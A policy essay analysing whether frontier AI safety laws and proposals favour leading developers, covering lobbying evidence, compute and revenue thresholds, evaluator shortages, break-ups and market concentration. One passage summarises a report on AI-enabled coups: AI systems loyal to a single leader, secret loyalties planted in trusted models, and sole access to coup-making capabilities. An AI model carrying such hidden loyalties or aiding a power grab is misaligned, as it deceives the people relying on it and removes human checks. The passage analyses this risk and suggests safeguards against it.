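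Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its donations are consistent with the view that regulation hurts start-ups. Brockman's donations are harder to explain if state safety laws protect OpenAI. The argument could still hold in a narrower form, in which the rules protect Anthropic and put its large rivals at a disadvantage. But testing and paperwork would cost OpenAI, Google or Meta a negligible share of their budgets. Only a rule that slowed them down or restricted their products could hurt them much.

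Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because it publishes open models that Anthropic and OpenAI can't buy up or outspend. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, so the cost of audits won't drive it out. A law could still stop it from releasing open-weight models, for example by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight models because they threaten its business. This concern resembles Stigler's point about industries that use the law against substitutes, and it would remain even if compliance cost nothing.

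Critics also point to the campaigners' donors. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and both fund organisations that warn about AI. Townhall infers that Anthropic's owners are paying for the demand for regulation. But both men were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so they may have invested because they were worried about AI. They have a financial interest either way, so such organisations have good reason to disclose who funds them.

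### Which companies lobby for regulation

The best general evidence comes from *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), a study of which American companies support stricter rules. Federal law requires lobbyists to report what they worked on, but not which side they took. Even a report that contains the word "support" may describe opposition to regulation, such as support for a resolution to cancel an environmental rule. The two economists therefore classified about 3,000 reports by hand and used them to train a program to classify the rest.

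In their model, no company lobbies for a rule that only raises the cost of each unit, such as a cigarette tax. But large companies can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs, as in the entry model, so they lobby for it. In 2009, for instance, Philip Morris supported a federal law that imposed costly testing and reporting on tobacco companies. Its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the law, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

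Macedoni and Weinberger compared more than 20,000 reports with the companies' accounts. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a stricter rule than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The gap was wider in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. Large companies might instead support rules to influence the details, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. The researchers tested these explanations with data on lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social responsibility, and the effect of size remained.

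The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2024 draft of the study, Macedoni and Weinberger used an earlier classification that labelled 97% of the reports with a clear position as supportive, compared with 79% of those they had classified by hand. The draft found that a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. In an industry shared by four equal companies, the same estimates imply a difference of about four points. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, puts the share of supportive reports at about two-thirds, which suggests that the classification has since changed substantially.

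The companies in the 2024 data also had average sales of $19 billion, and all of them were listed on the stock market or otherwise published accounts. The "small" companies in such a study are much larger than most start-ups. The results are therefore better evidence of differences between established companies than of how those companies treat newcomers.

Another finding is that companies with large physical investments, heavy debts and equipment with few other uses tend to oppose stricter rules. A chemical plant may need rebuilding to meet a new standard, while a technology company can adapt more easily. AI developers depend on very expensive data centres, but they can use the same chips to test models as to train them. By this reasoning, they should object less to testing requirements than to a limit on development, which could leave some chips idle. Amodei's support for a slower pace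 is therefore harder to explain by self-interest than his support for tests, unless he expects a slowdown to preserve Anthropic's lead.

Even if leading AI companies want such rules, they may not get them. The Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation* examined American states and found no significant link between the number of restrictions on an industry and either the average size of its firms or the share of workers at the largest ones. If big companies regularly obtained rules to exclude small ones, industries dominated by big companies should have had more rules. But counting restrictions is a crude test, because one licence requirement can exclude more firms than many minor rules combined.

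### What policy experts feared

Interviews suggest that AI companies more often sought weak regulation than rules that would keep rivals out, at least in early 2024. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition covers companies getting a useful law weakened as well as getting a harmful one passed.

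Most of the experts worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting themselves from competitors, a reason that is out of date now that Anthropic's revenue is so large. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, and this argument has become stronger as training has grown more expensive.

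The experts also described how companies exert influence. The number of interviews that mentioned each channel was as follows:

- Setting the agenda, for example by promoting voluntary safety policies as the model for legislation: 15
- Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners: 13
- Funding or collaborating with academics: 10
- Controlling what information officials receive: 9
- The prestige of technical experts and executives: 7
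- Influence through the media: 7

These numbers reflect what experts noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Lobbying records do confirm the imbalance in resources, since industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Newcomers lobby too. The French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a government minister, pressed for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

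One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they can avoid spending more while their competitors have to match them. This explanation fits SB 53 well. Such a rule would be a small barrier to entry and a weak safety standard. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture may themselves serve the accuser's interests. For example, an investor in unregulated start-ups gains from discrediting a safety law.

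### Motive and effect

A rule has the same direct effect whatever a company's reasons for supporting it, so it can reduce risk even if one developer lobbied for it to ruin a rival. Economists call alliances of selfish and sincere supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers who profited when religious campaigners closed the bars on Sundays. The R Street Institute points out in its review of the theory that these alliances need not be cynical.

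*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulators can be captured without being corrupt. Drug regulators approved large companies' products faster partly because they already knew those companies, and an AI regulator staffed by sincere experts could likewise favor established companies over new ones. The paper also predicts pressure from outside the industry, since teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals may want a regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

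Motives still help predict which details of a law need checking. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable organisation. Sacks objects that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Karpf's objection is about pay. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000, so an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that, $80,000, would probably end up applying for a job there.

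Whether or not these suspicions about METR are fair, an evaluator's independence affects both safety and competition. If it goes easy on one company, that company can keep developing AI quickly while its rivals bear the full cost of the tests. Karpf thinks such monitoring works only when the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Public funding would also end evaluators' dependence on the companies' investors, and regulators could rotate evaluators between companies to keep them from growing too close to the people they evaluate.

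## Rules that spare smaller developers: thresholds, tiers and shared testing

A leading company can use a safety law to keep rivals out only if the law covers those rivals, and most laws and bills on frontier AI place few or no duties on small developers. Each of these laws and bills sets a *coverage threshold*, a level of computing power, revenue or spending above which its duties apply.

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a company with no customers can still train a dangerous model. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company, because training a very large model is expensive.

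Experts disagree about which measure should come first. Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing SB 1047. In comments on its draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed that computing power combined with other tests is the best choice for now, because officials can measure and verify computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), prefer rules that apply to a developer as a whole rather than to its models or their uses.

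The most detailed thresholds are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. A rival draft by Anthropic became public in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework that the company published in June, and the table uses that framework's thresholds. New York and Illinois define covered developers much as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

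| Law or bill | Computing power used in training | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
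| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models (in force) | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
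| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year |

Each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers also have to follow a published safety framework, pay for an outside audit every year and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers must also hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

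*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, counts roughly five companies in the top tier but doesn't name them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google easily exceed both dollar thresholds. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon almost certainly do too, so their place in the tier depends on whether they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. California's revenue test covers much the same companies. Legislators raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The lower threshold would have covered smaller companies as well.

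### The dispute over 10²⁵ operations

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for the leading models. He argued that rules meant for the frontier would therefore reach smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

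Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a threshold of 10²⁶ misses some of the most capable models in the world. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but said it might leave out some powerful models.

Both men could be right, since Sacks is describing the largest training runs and McCandlish is describing the typical model of one leading company. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because developers rarely publish the figures and it is unclear what should count towards the total.

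McCandlish's point applies more to models than to companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would be in the top tier once it trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its reports and safety framework would have to cover only models above that threshold. A capable Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt from both requirements. A newcomer that built an equally capable model the same way, and never trained a larger one, would have no duties under the bill.

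This gap will widen if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2029. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds, which they must review every two years, but never lower them. This protects small developers from a sudden extension of the law, but it also prevents officials from extending the law to models below the thresholds if those become dangerous. The Canary Institute wants the computing threshold to be adjustable downwards. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold to keep up with more efficient methods, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

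### What a money test changes

Sacks would be right if the only test were a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply the rules only to developers that also meet one of the two financial tests in the table. The start-up with $1 billion to last two years meets neither, however large its model.

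The next table applies the thresholds to this start-up and two other invented companies. It assumes that all three sell in Europe.

| Company | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no sales and a model of 2 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| The same start-up with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Exempt | Covered |
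| The same start-up after spending $1 billion and selling $60 million | Lighter duties | Middle tier | Exempt | Covered |
| Laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year, with no sales and a model of 2 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Company with $10 billion in annual revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is ten times as high as Anthropic's, but its middle tier begins at a third of the annual spending, because it counts $1 billion over three years instead of one. It therefore requires audits of a start-up that Anthropic's draft would exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not start-ups. That is true of the top tier, but a start-up enters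 the lowest tier when it begins training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sacks's objection applies best to the European rules, because they have the lower computing threshold and no financial test.

Some newcomers could soon cross these thresholds. WIRED (2026) quotes an Anthropic official who finds it hard to imagine a start-up with enough revenue to be covered, then names three that might be: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral. Each has raised billions of dollars, though their revenue is far below that of the leaders. Safe Superintelligence has more than $3 billion in funding, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which criticised an earlier draft of the federal bill for using revenue as its only test. A laboratory with $3 billion in funding and no sales would have had no duties under that draft. It would be in the lowest tier of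 the FRONTIER Act if it trained a large enough model, and it would have all the duties in Anthropic's draft if it spent the $3 billion on research in less than three years.

Detailed definitions can also cover companies that the drafters probably meant to spare. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A draft statute by Dean Ball treats holding 25% of the votes as control, so a start-up could count as part of a large technology company that had bought a quarter of it. The FRONTIER Act also counts both the original training run and later modifications. One could read this as covering a start-up that only adapts someone else's very large open-weight model, and the drafters should clarify whether it does.

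### What an exemption does to the race

If a law exempts small developers, its compliance costs can drive out only companies near or above the threshold, so forcing companies out can't be the law's main effect on those below it.

Investors still consider the compliance costs a start-up would face if it grew past a threshold. Suppose those costs would total $100 million over the start-up's life, and one start-up in ten grows that large. The expected cost at entry is then $10 million, or 1% of an entry cost of $1 billion. In the entry model, with the same uncertainty about market size as before, a 1% cost has about a 3% chance of removing a firm, compared with 28% for a 10% cost. Some companies may also stop growing just below a threshold, as banks do.

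Exemptions add risk because no safety floor stops exempt companies from cutting corners. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three large developers meet the floor and each has an independent 3% chance of causing a disaster, while an exempt start-up has a 6% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 14.2%. If the law covered the start-up and reduced its risk to 3%, the total would fall to 11.5%. If the cost of compliance closed the start-up, the total would fall to 8.7%. On safety alone, covering the start-up is the better choice in this example, even if it closes as a result. An exemption makes sense if the start-up's models are too weak to do much harm, or if the competition it brings is worth the extra risk.

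WIRED suggests that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size. This is a good argument against thresholds based only on revenue, but a weaker one against thresholds based on computing power, if models below the threshold are less dangerous.

Legislators can reduce the risk from exempt companies without covering all of them. The EU lets the Commission apply its stricter rules to a smaller model it considers dangerous enough. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model, even in the lowest tier, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But only the verification organisations have to alert the Secretary to such a risk, and they work only for top-tier developers. The Canary Institute concludes that this early-warning system covers about five developers.

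### When testing becomes the barrier

A start-up that can afford a test may still have to wait for one. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators yet. A shortage of evaluators can make the wait much longer than the test.

The simplest model of a queue shows how. If the country's assessors can complete c tests a year and developers request d, the average time from request to result is

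1 / (c − d)

years. The formula assumes that requests come at random and that some tests take much longer than others. Suppose c is 12, so that a test takes a month on average. With six requests a year, a developer waits two months for its result. With nine it waits four months, and with 11 it waits a year, which would use up half of the start-up's money.

Real queues could be worse because requests come in clusters, as the leading companies' releases did in November 2026. Amuse on X adds that a company with billions in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory with 12 engineers can't.

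A queue does more harm if developers have to wait for the result before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers can keep releasing models while verification organisations assess the companies continuously and report at least every six months. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary can then order a suspension of up to 45 days, followed by a final order of up to 90 days, which the Secretary can renew only on fresh findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government has to justify the order.

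Even a temporary order could put a small developer out of business. A 45-day suspension followed by a 90-day one would use up about $185 million of the start-up's money, and Amuse on X warns that investors and engineers may leave before the case ends.

Because assessors are scarce, the bill doesn't require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. But a single organisation with room for one client would start that year for all of them, so five companies could end up competing to hire it. A company that missed the deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day.

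Companies in the middle tier get no such allowance. Once the law has been in force for a year, a newcomer to the tier has 90 days to write its safety framework, register, and retain an auditor with experience of frontier models. If it can't find one, it faces the same maximum fine, which is nearly three-quarters of what the start-up spends in a day but less than half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue. The allowance for assessor availability therefore helps the largest companies, while those most likely to struggle to find an auditor have a fixed deadline.

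The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the market for verification organisations every year. Its reports must cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry. The reports should reveal a shortage, but nothing happens automatically if they find long waits. Amuse on X calls the review useful but late, since the government could build capacity before the duty begins.

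Anthropic's draft makes it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. A developer's investors would face little risk of an arbitrary refusal, but the public would have less protection. The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to suspend a model first and debate the decision afterwards. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information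 from inside the company.

A law that requires approval before release would make developers wait in line for review. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also calls for mandatory vetting and compares it to the checks on other products that can endanger the public.

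Sacks warns of queues under a system of this kind, the proposed body modelled on FINRA. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he adds that the federal drug and aviation agencies take years to approve new products, and that China would win the AI race in the meantime.

The objection is sound for any system that requires approval before a developer can release a model. It has much less force against the FRONTIER Act, under which a slow assessor delays a report but not the model's release. It also depends on assessors' capacity. By the queue formula, doubling that capacity from 12 tests a year to 24 would cut the wait for 11 developers from a year to about four weeks.

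### Sharing the cost and shortening the wait

Government testing would spare start-ups the cost of outside evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the testing first and gradually hand it over to approved private assessors if a healthy market develops. CAISI already tests models for five companies, but IFP estimates that it has less than a fifth of the money it needs. According to the Canary Institute, the FRONTIER Act provides no funding for the new office that would run its system. If the government offers free tests without enough testers, developers will face delays instead of fees, and delays are the hardest burden for start-ups to bear.

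Fees based on revenue could fill the gap. At Anthropic's revenue rate in November 2026, a 0.1% levy on that company alone would raise $81 million a year, nearly all of the $84 million that CAISI is thought to need. Start-ups with no sales would pay nothing, but neither would well-funded laboratories with no sales, so the fee might have to depend on spending too. An agency funded by a few companies' fees may also hesitate to offend them, unless Congress fixes the levy in law.

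Fines could also depend on a company's size. Anthropic's framework proposes penalties that rise with global revenue. The Canary Institute suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For Anthropic that would be $81 million a day, enough to influence a decision about whether to release a model early. A start-up would still face the full $1 million a day, so this formula raises the fine for large companies without lowering it for small ones.

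Developers could also share tests. Suppose a good test for biological weapons costs $10 million to design and $1 million to run. A developer working alone pays $11 million, while each of ten that share the design pays $2 million. Anthropic's framework suggests a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of evaluators in the most serious cases. Random assignment would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient assessor. But if all developers use the same test, they will all miss the same risks, and they may learn to train their models to pass it. Joint work among rivals may also raise antitrust questions, and Sacks has told the leading companies to stop pretending that they need an exemption from antitrust law.

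Amuse on X proposes smaller changes that would help regardless of who does the testing. Assessors would publish their waiting times and give written reasons when a model fails. Developers could take valid results from one assessor to another without repeating a year's work. Because easier switching could reward the most lenient assessor, the commentary also suggests that officials periodically test the assessors.

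Security is harder to share than testing. California's law sets up CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would support safety testing as well as research. A small developer could test a model there without building its own secure laboratory, but it would still have to protect the weights on its own machines, where it trains and runs the model. A building that held several companies' weights would also be a more valuable target for thieves, so it would need better protection than any one company would need alone.

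A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay directly. The 1938 drug law set one, and a company could start selling after it passed if the FDA hadn't objected. A similar rule for AI would let investors calculate the longest possible wait. But a model could then go on sale because officials ran out of time. Officials might also refuse difficult applications to meet the deadline, and a refusal is worse for a start-up than a delay. The rule would work only if the regulator had enough staff to finish most reviews in time.

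Phasing in the duties would give assessors time to train and newcomers time to prepare. Anthropic's framework would require outside evaluation within six months of the law's passage, even though Anthropic acknowledges that assessors are scarce. Legislators could instead start each tier's duties once enough assessors are available, and give a company that has just crossed a threshold a year, rather than 90 days, to find one. The drawback is that a fast-growing company would go a year without an outside check.

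## Safety floors and the aim of spreading AI power

Exemptions keep a safety law from shutting out small developers, but they don't reduce the power of the companies that already lead. Some researchers and politicians want *deconcentration*, meaning policy that aims to spread AI capability among more holders, or more equally. One way to do this is to break up companies that own data centres as well as AI models and popular apps.

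More developers could mean a fiercer race, so people who want to spread AI power often want a safety floor too. Vipra and Korinek advise governments to keep the market open to new firms while holding existing ones to high safety standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one expert agency to enforce safety testing and promote competition. These aims can conflict because large companies bear a safety floor's fixed costs most easily, and breaking them up would leave smaller companies to bear those costs.

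### When one company becomes three

Suppose a developer earns $1.2 billion a year and spends $50 million on compliance. A court splits it into three equal companies, each of which trains its own models and has to pass the same tests.

| | Original company | Each successor | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1.2 billion | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| Compliance cost, if the law applies | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million |
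| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 4.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Above a $500 million revenue threshold? | Yes | No | Each counts separately |

If the original company's profit before compliance costs was 10% of its revenue, it made $70 million a year after them. Each successor makes $40 million before compliance costs, pays $50 million for compliance and so loses $10 million a year. Two of them could merge, pay for compliance once and make $30 million a year. Unless the authorities blocked the merger, the cost of meeting the safety floor would undo part of the break-up.

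But the successors may never have to pay, because each earns less than the $500 million at which the main duties of California's law begin. They can then afford to stay separate, but they compete without the safety floor that was supposed to keep the extra competitors from racing. The break-up triples the cost of the floor if the threshold is low enough to cover the successors, and removes most of the floor's duties if it is not.

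Neither problem would be serious at today's leading companies. A third of Anthropic would still earn about $27 billion a year at the November 2026 rate, and the floor's $50 million cost is 0.2% of that. Anthropic would have to split into more than 160 equal parts before each fell below California's threshold. Three successors would have far more trouble each paying for their own research. If research and training cost the original company $20 billion a year and each successor spent the same, they would spend an extra $40 billion between them, 400 times the extra cost of compliance. The floor's cost is an obstacle to a break-up mainly when the company is middle-sized or the floor costs much more than $50 million.

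A court could also split the data centres, the models and the apps into three companies. Only one would develop models, so the total compliance cost would stay at $50 million. But that company would lose the revenue from the other two businesses, and might therefore fall below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't escape its duties by splitting into subsidiaries. This rule wouldn't help after a real break-up, which is meant to end common control. The same shareholders might own all the successors at first, but if no shareholder has enough votes to control the companies, the law would count each company's revenue separately. Legislators could close the gap by keeping any company that inherits a covered developer's models under the law for, say, five years, whatever it earns.

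A threshold based on capability would apply to the model instead of the company. The day after the break-up, all three successors would hold the same model, so a law that covered it before would still cover it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this approach, describing pacing as control over when companies develop AI above a specified capability level.

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, and the tests are one of the costs an exemption is meant to spare small developers. Computing power is easier to observe. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can track the scarce chips and energy that large training runs need, although this depends on scale remaining the main source of progress. A law could use computing power to decide who takes a cheap screening test, and the test result to decide who has to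 meet the full floor.

### The case for fewer developers

A government could instead accept that there will be few developers and try to benefit from it. Vipra and Korinek report that some AI safety researchers argue a small number of developers is easier to monitor. For example, an agency with 60 specialists can assign 20 to each of three companies, but only six or seven to each of nine.

Small groups also reach agreement more easily. If each company independently has a 90% chance of accepting a safety agreement, the chance that all of them accept is 73% for three companies and 39% for nine. But companies that can easily agree on safety can also agree on prices, and The American Conservative predicts that Amodei's plan for pacing would produce a cartel. Vipra and Korinek warn that companies might evaluate one another's models and agree to be lenient. They suggest that competition authorities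 publish guidance on which safety agreements they will permit.

With fewer developers, thieves also have fewer places to steal model weights from. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of succeeding at any one company. With three companies, the chance that they succeed somewhere is 27%. Splitting one developer into three would raise the risk immediately, because each successor would hold a copy of the same model. But the calculation assumes that attackers try equally hard everywhere. If only one company were left, a state-backed group could assign all its hackers to it.

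Vipra and Korinek add that a company in a concentrated market may bear more of the harm its products cause. Suppose a serious accident would lead governments to restrict AI, costing the industry $100 billion in profits. A $2 billion precaution that lowered the chance of that accident by ten percentage points would be worth $10 billion to the industry. A company with half the market would gain $5 billion from the precaution and would pay for it, while a company with a tenth of the market would gain only $1 billion and wouldn't.

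This reasoning covers only the industry's own losses. If a model helps someone release a virus, the victims' losses don't reduce any developer's profits unless the victims can sue. Liability law can therefore make developers bear more of the harm without reducing their number, although a small company might go bankrupt before paying. Amodei (2026) wants to keep this pressure, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from liability.

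Concentration might not slow AI development. Vipra and Korinek note that a dominant company has larger profits to spend and more bargaining power over chip suppliers and engineers, so it might build more powerful models sooner than several smaller companies would.

### The case against

Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to increase lobbying, because each company has more money at stake. A safety floor that left only a few companies in the market might therefore weaken over time. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn of a weak federal standard that the industry writes for itself and that bans stricter state laws. They compare it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported. That law included optional audits, while many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

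Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's October draft bill would override certain state laws, including some in force in California.

When much of the economy relies on one model, a single fault can also do damage throughout it. Vipra and Korinek describe how a model's biases can spread to every product built on it, how someone can tamper with its training data, and how its owner can cut off customers. A government can also cut off customers, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend its newest models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, relays a Financial Times report that, partly because of the suspension, the British government was studying what it would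 cost to lose access to leading American models.

Having several suppliers makes a total failure much less likely. If each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a long outage, a market with one supplier has a 1% chance of stopping completely. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least one stops rises to about 3%, but the chance that all three stop is only one in a million. The successors of a single company wouldn't be independent at first, because they would all run the same model with the same flaws.

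Competition also lowers prices. In the entry model, if a service costs $20 to supply and the most any buyer would pay is $100, a single firm charges $60 and three firms charge $40. Vipra and Korinek point out that when a product harms other people, higher prices have one benefit, which is that customers use less of it.

A few people could also use advanced AI to take political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. People who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did the same work and were loyal to one leader would remove this check. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could have sole access to the capabilities that a coup requires.

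The number of developers matters most for sole access. A company with a long lead has capabilities nobody else can match, but if three companies are evenly matched, two could use their capabilities to resist an abuse by the third. However, three companies also have three groups of insiders who might attempt an abuse, and a secret loyalty could be dangerous in any model that an army or a government uses widely. A safety floor can reduce these dangers without changing the number of developers, by requiring them to look for hidden loyalties, guard against their own insiders and disclose how they use unreleased models. The testing rules discussed so far cover weapons and cyberattacks much more than coups.

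### Baker and Amodei on distributing AI

These arguments figured together in an August 2026 dispute between Amodei and Gavin Baker, a technology investor. On the *All-In* podcast, Baker said he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Baker withdrew the claim but kept his broader criticism that Amodei's warnings encourage regulation, and that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few chosen companies and politicians. He wanted to distribute AI capability widely instead.

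Amodei replied on X that this was a false choice, because the effect of regulation depends on what it requires. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because models improve as developers use more computing power. Open-weight models help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

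He also claimed that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, such as exemptions for small companies, stricter tests for the most capable models, and a limit on the leaders' pace that lets challengers catch up. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

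Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open compared with the size of their market, whereas frontier AI has room for only a few companies even without regulation.

### Do lighter rules help challengers catch up?

Amodei's examples would help challengers in different ways. An exemption could save a start-up that spends $500 million a year up to $50 million, while paying that much would hardly slow the leaders. The exemption would remove a disadvantage that the law would otherwise create, but it would leave the start-up about as far behind as it would be with no law at all.

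The same point limits the evidence against regulation in general. A Cato Institute commentary cites a study by Bailey and Thomas, which found that fewer new firms opened in more heavily regulated American industries between 1998 and 2011. That finding gives more reason to worry about rules that apply equally to everyone than about rules that exempt newcomers.

A limit on the leaders' pace could do more to spread AI power. Suppose a leader gains 12 points a year on some measure of capability, and a challenger 12 points behind improves just as fast, so the gap never closes. If a law holds the leader to eight points a year, the gap shrinks by four points a year and the challenger catches up in three years. However, this assumes that the challenger makes its own discoveries. If it mainly repeats what the leader did a year earlier, it will soon slow to eight points a year as well, and the gap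 will settle at eight points.

Amodei's November proposals include a limit of this kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders in early December. Its developer could therefore have an equally capable research tool about three days after a leader's 90-day wait ended, if the wait didn't apply to followers and the leader had released its model as soon as it was ready.

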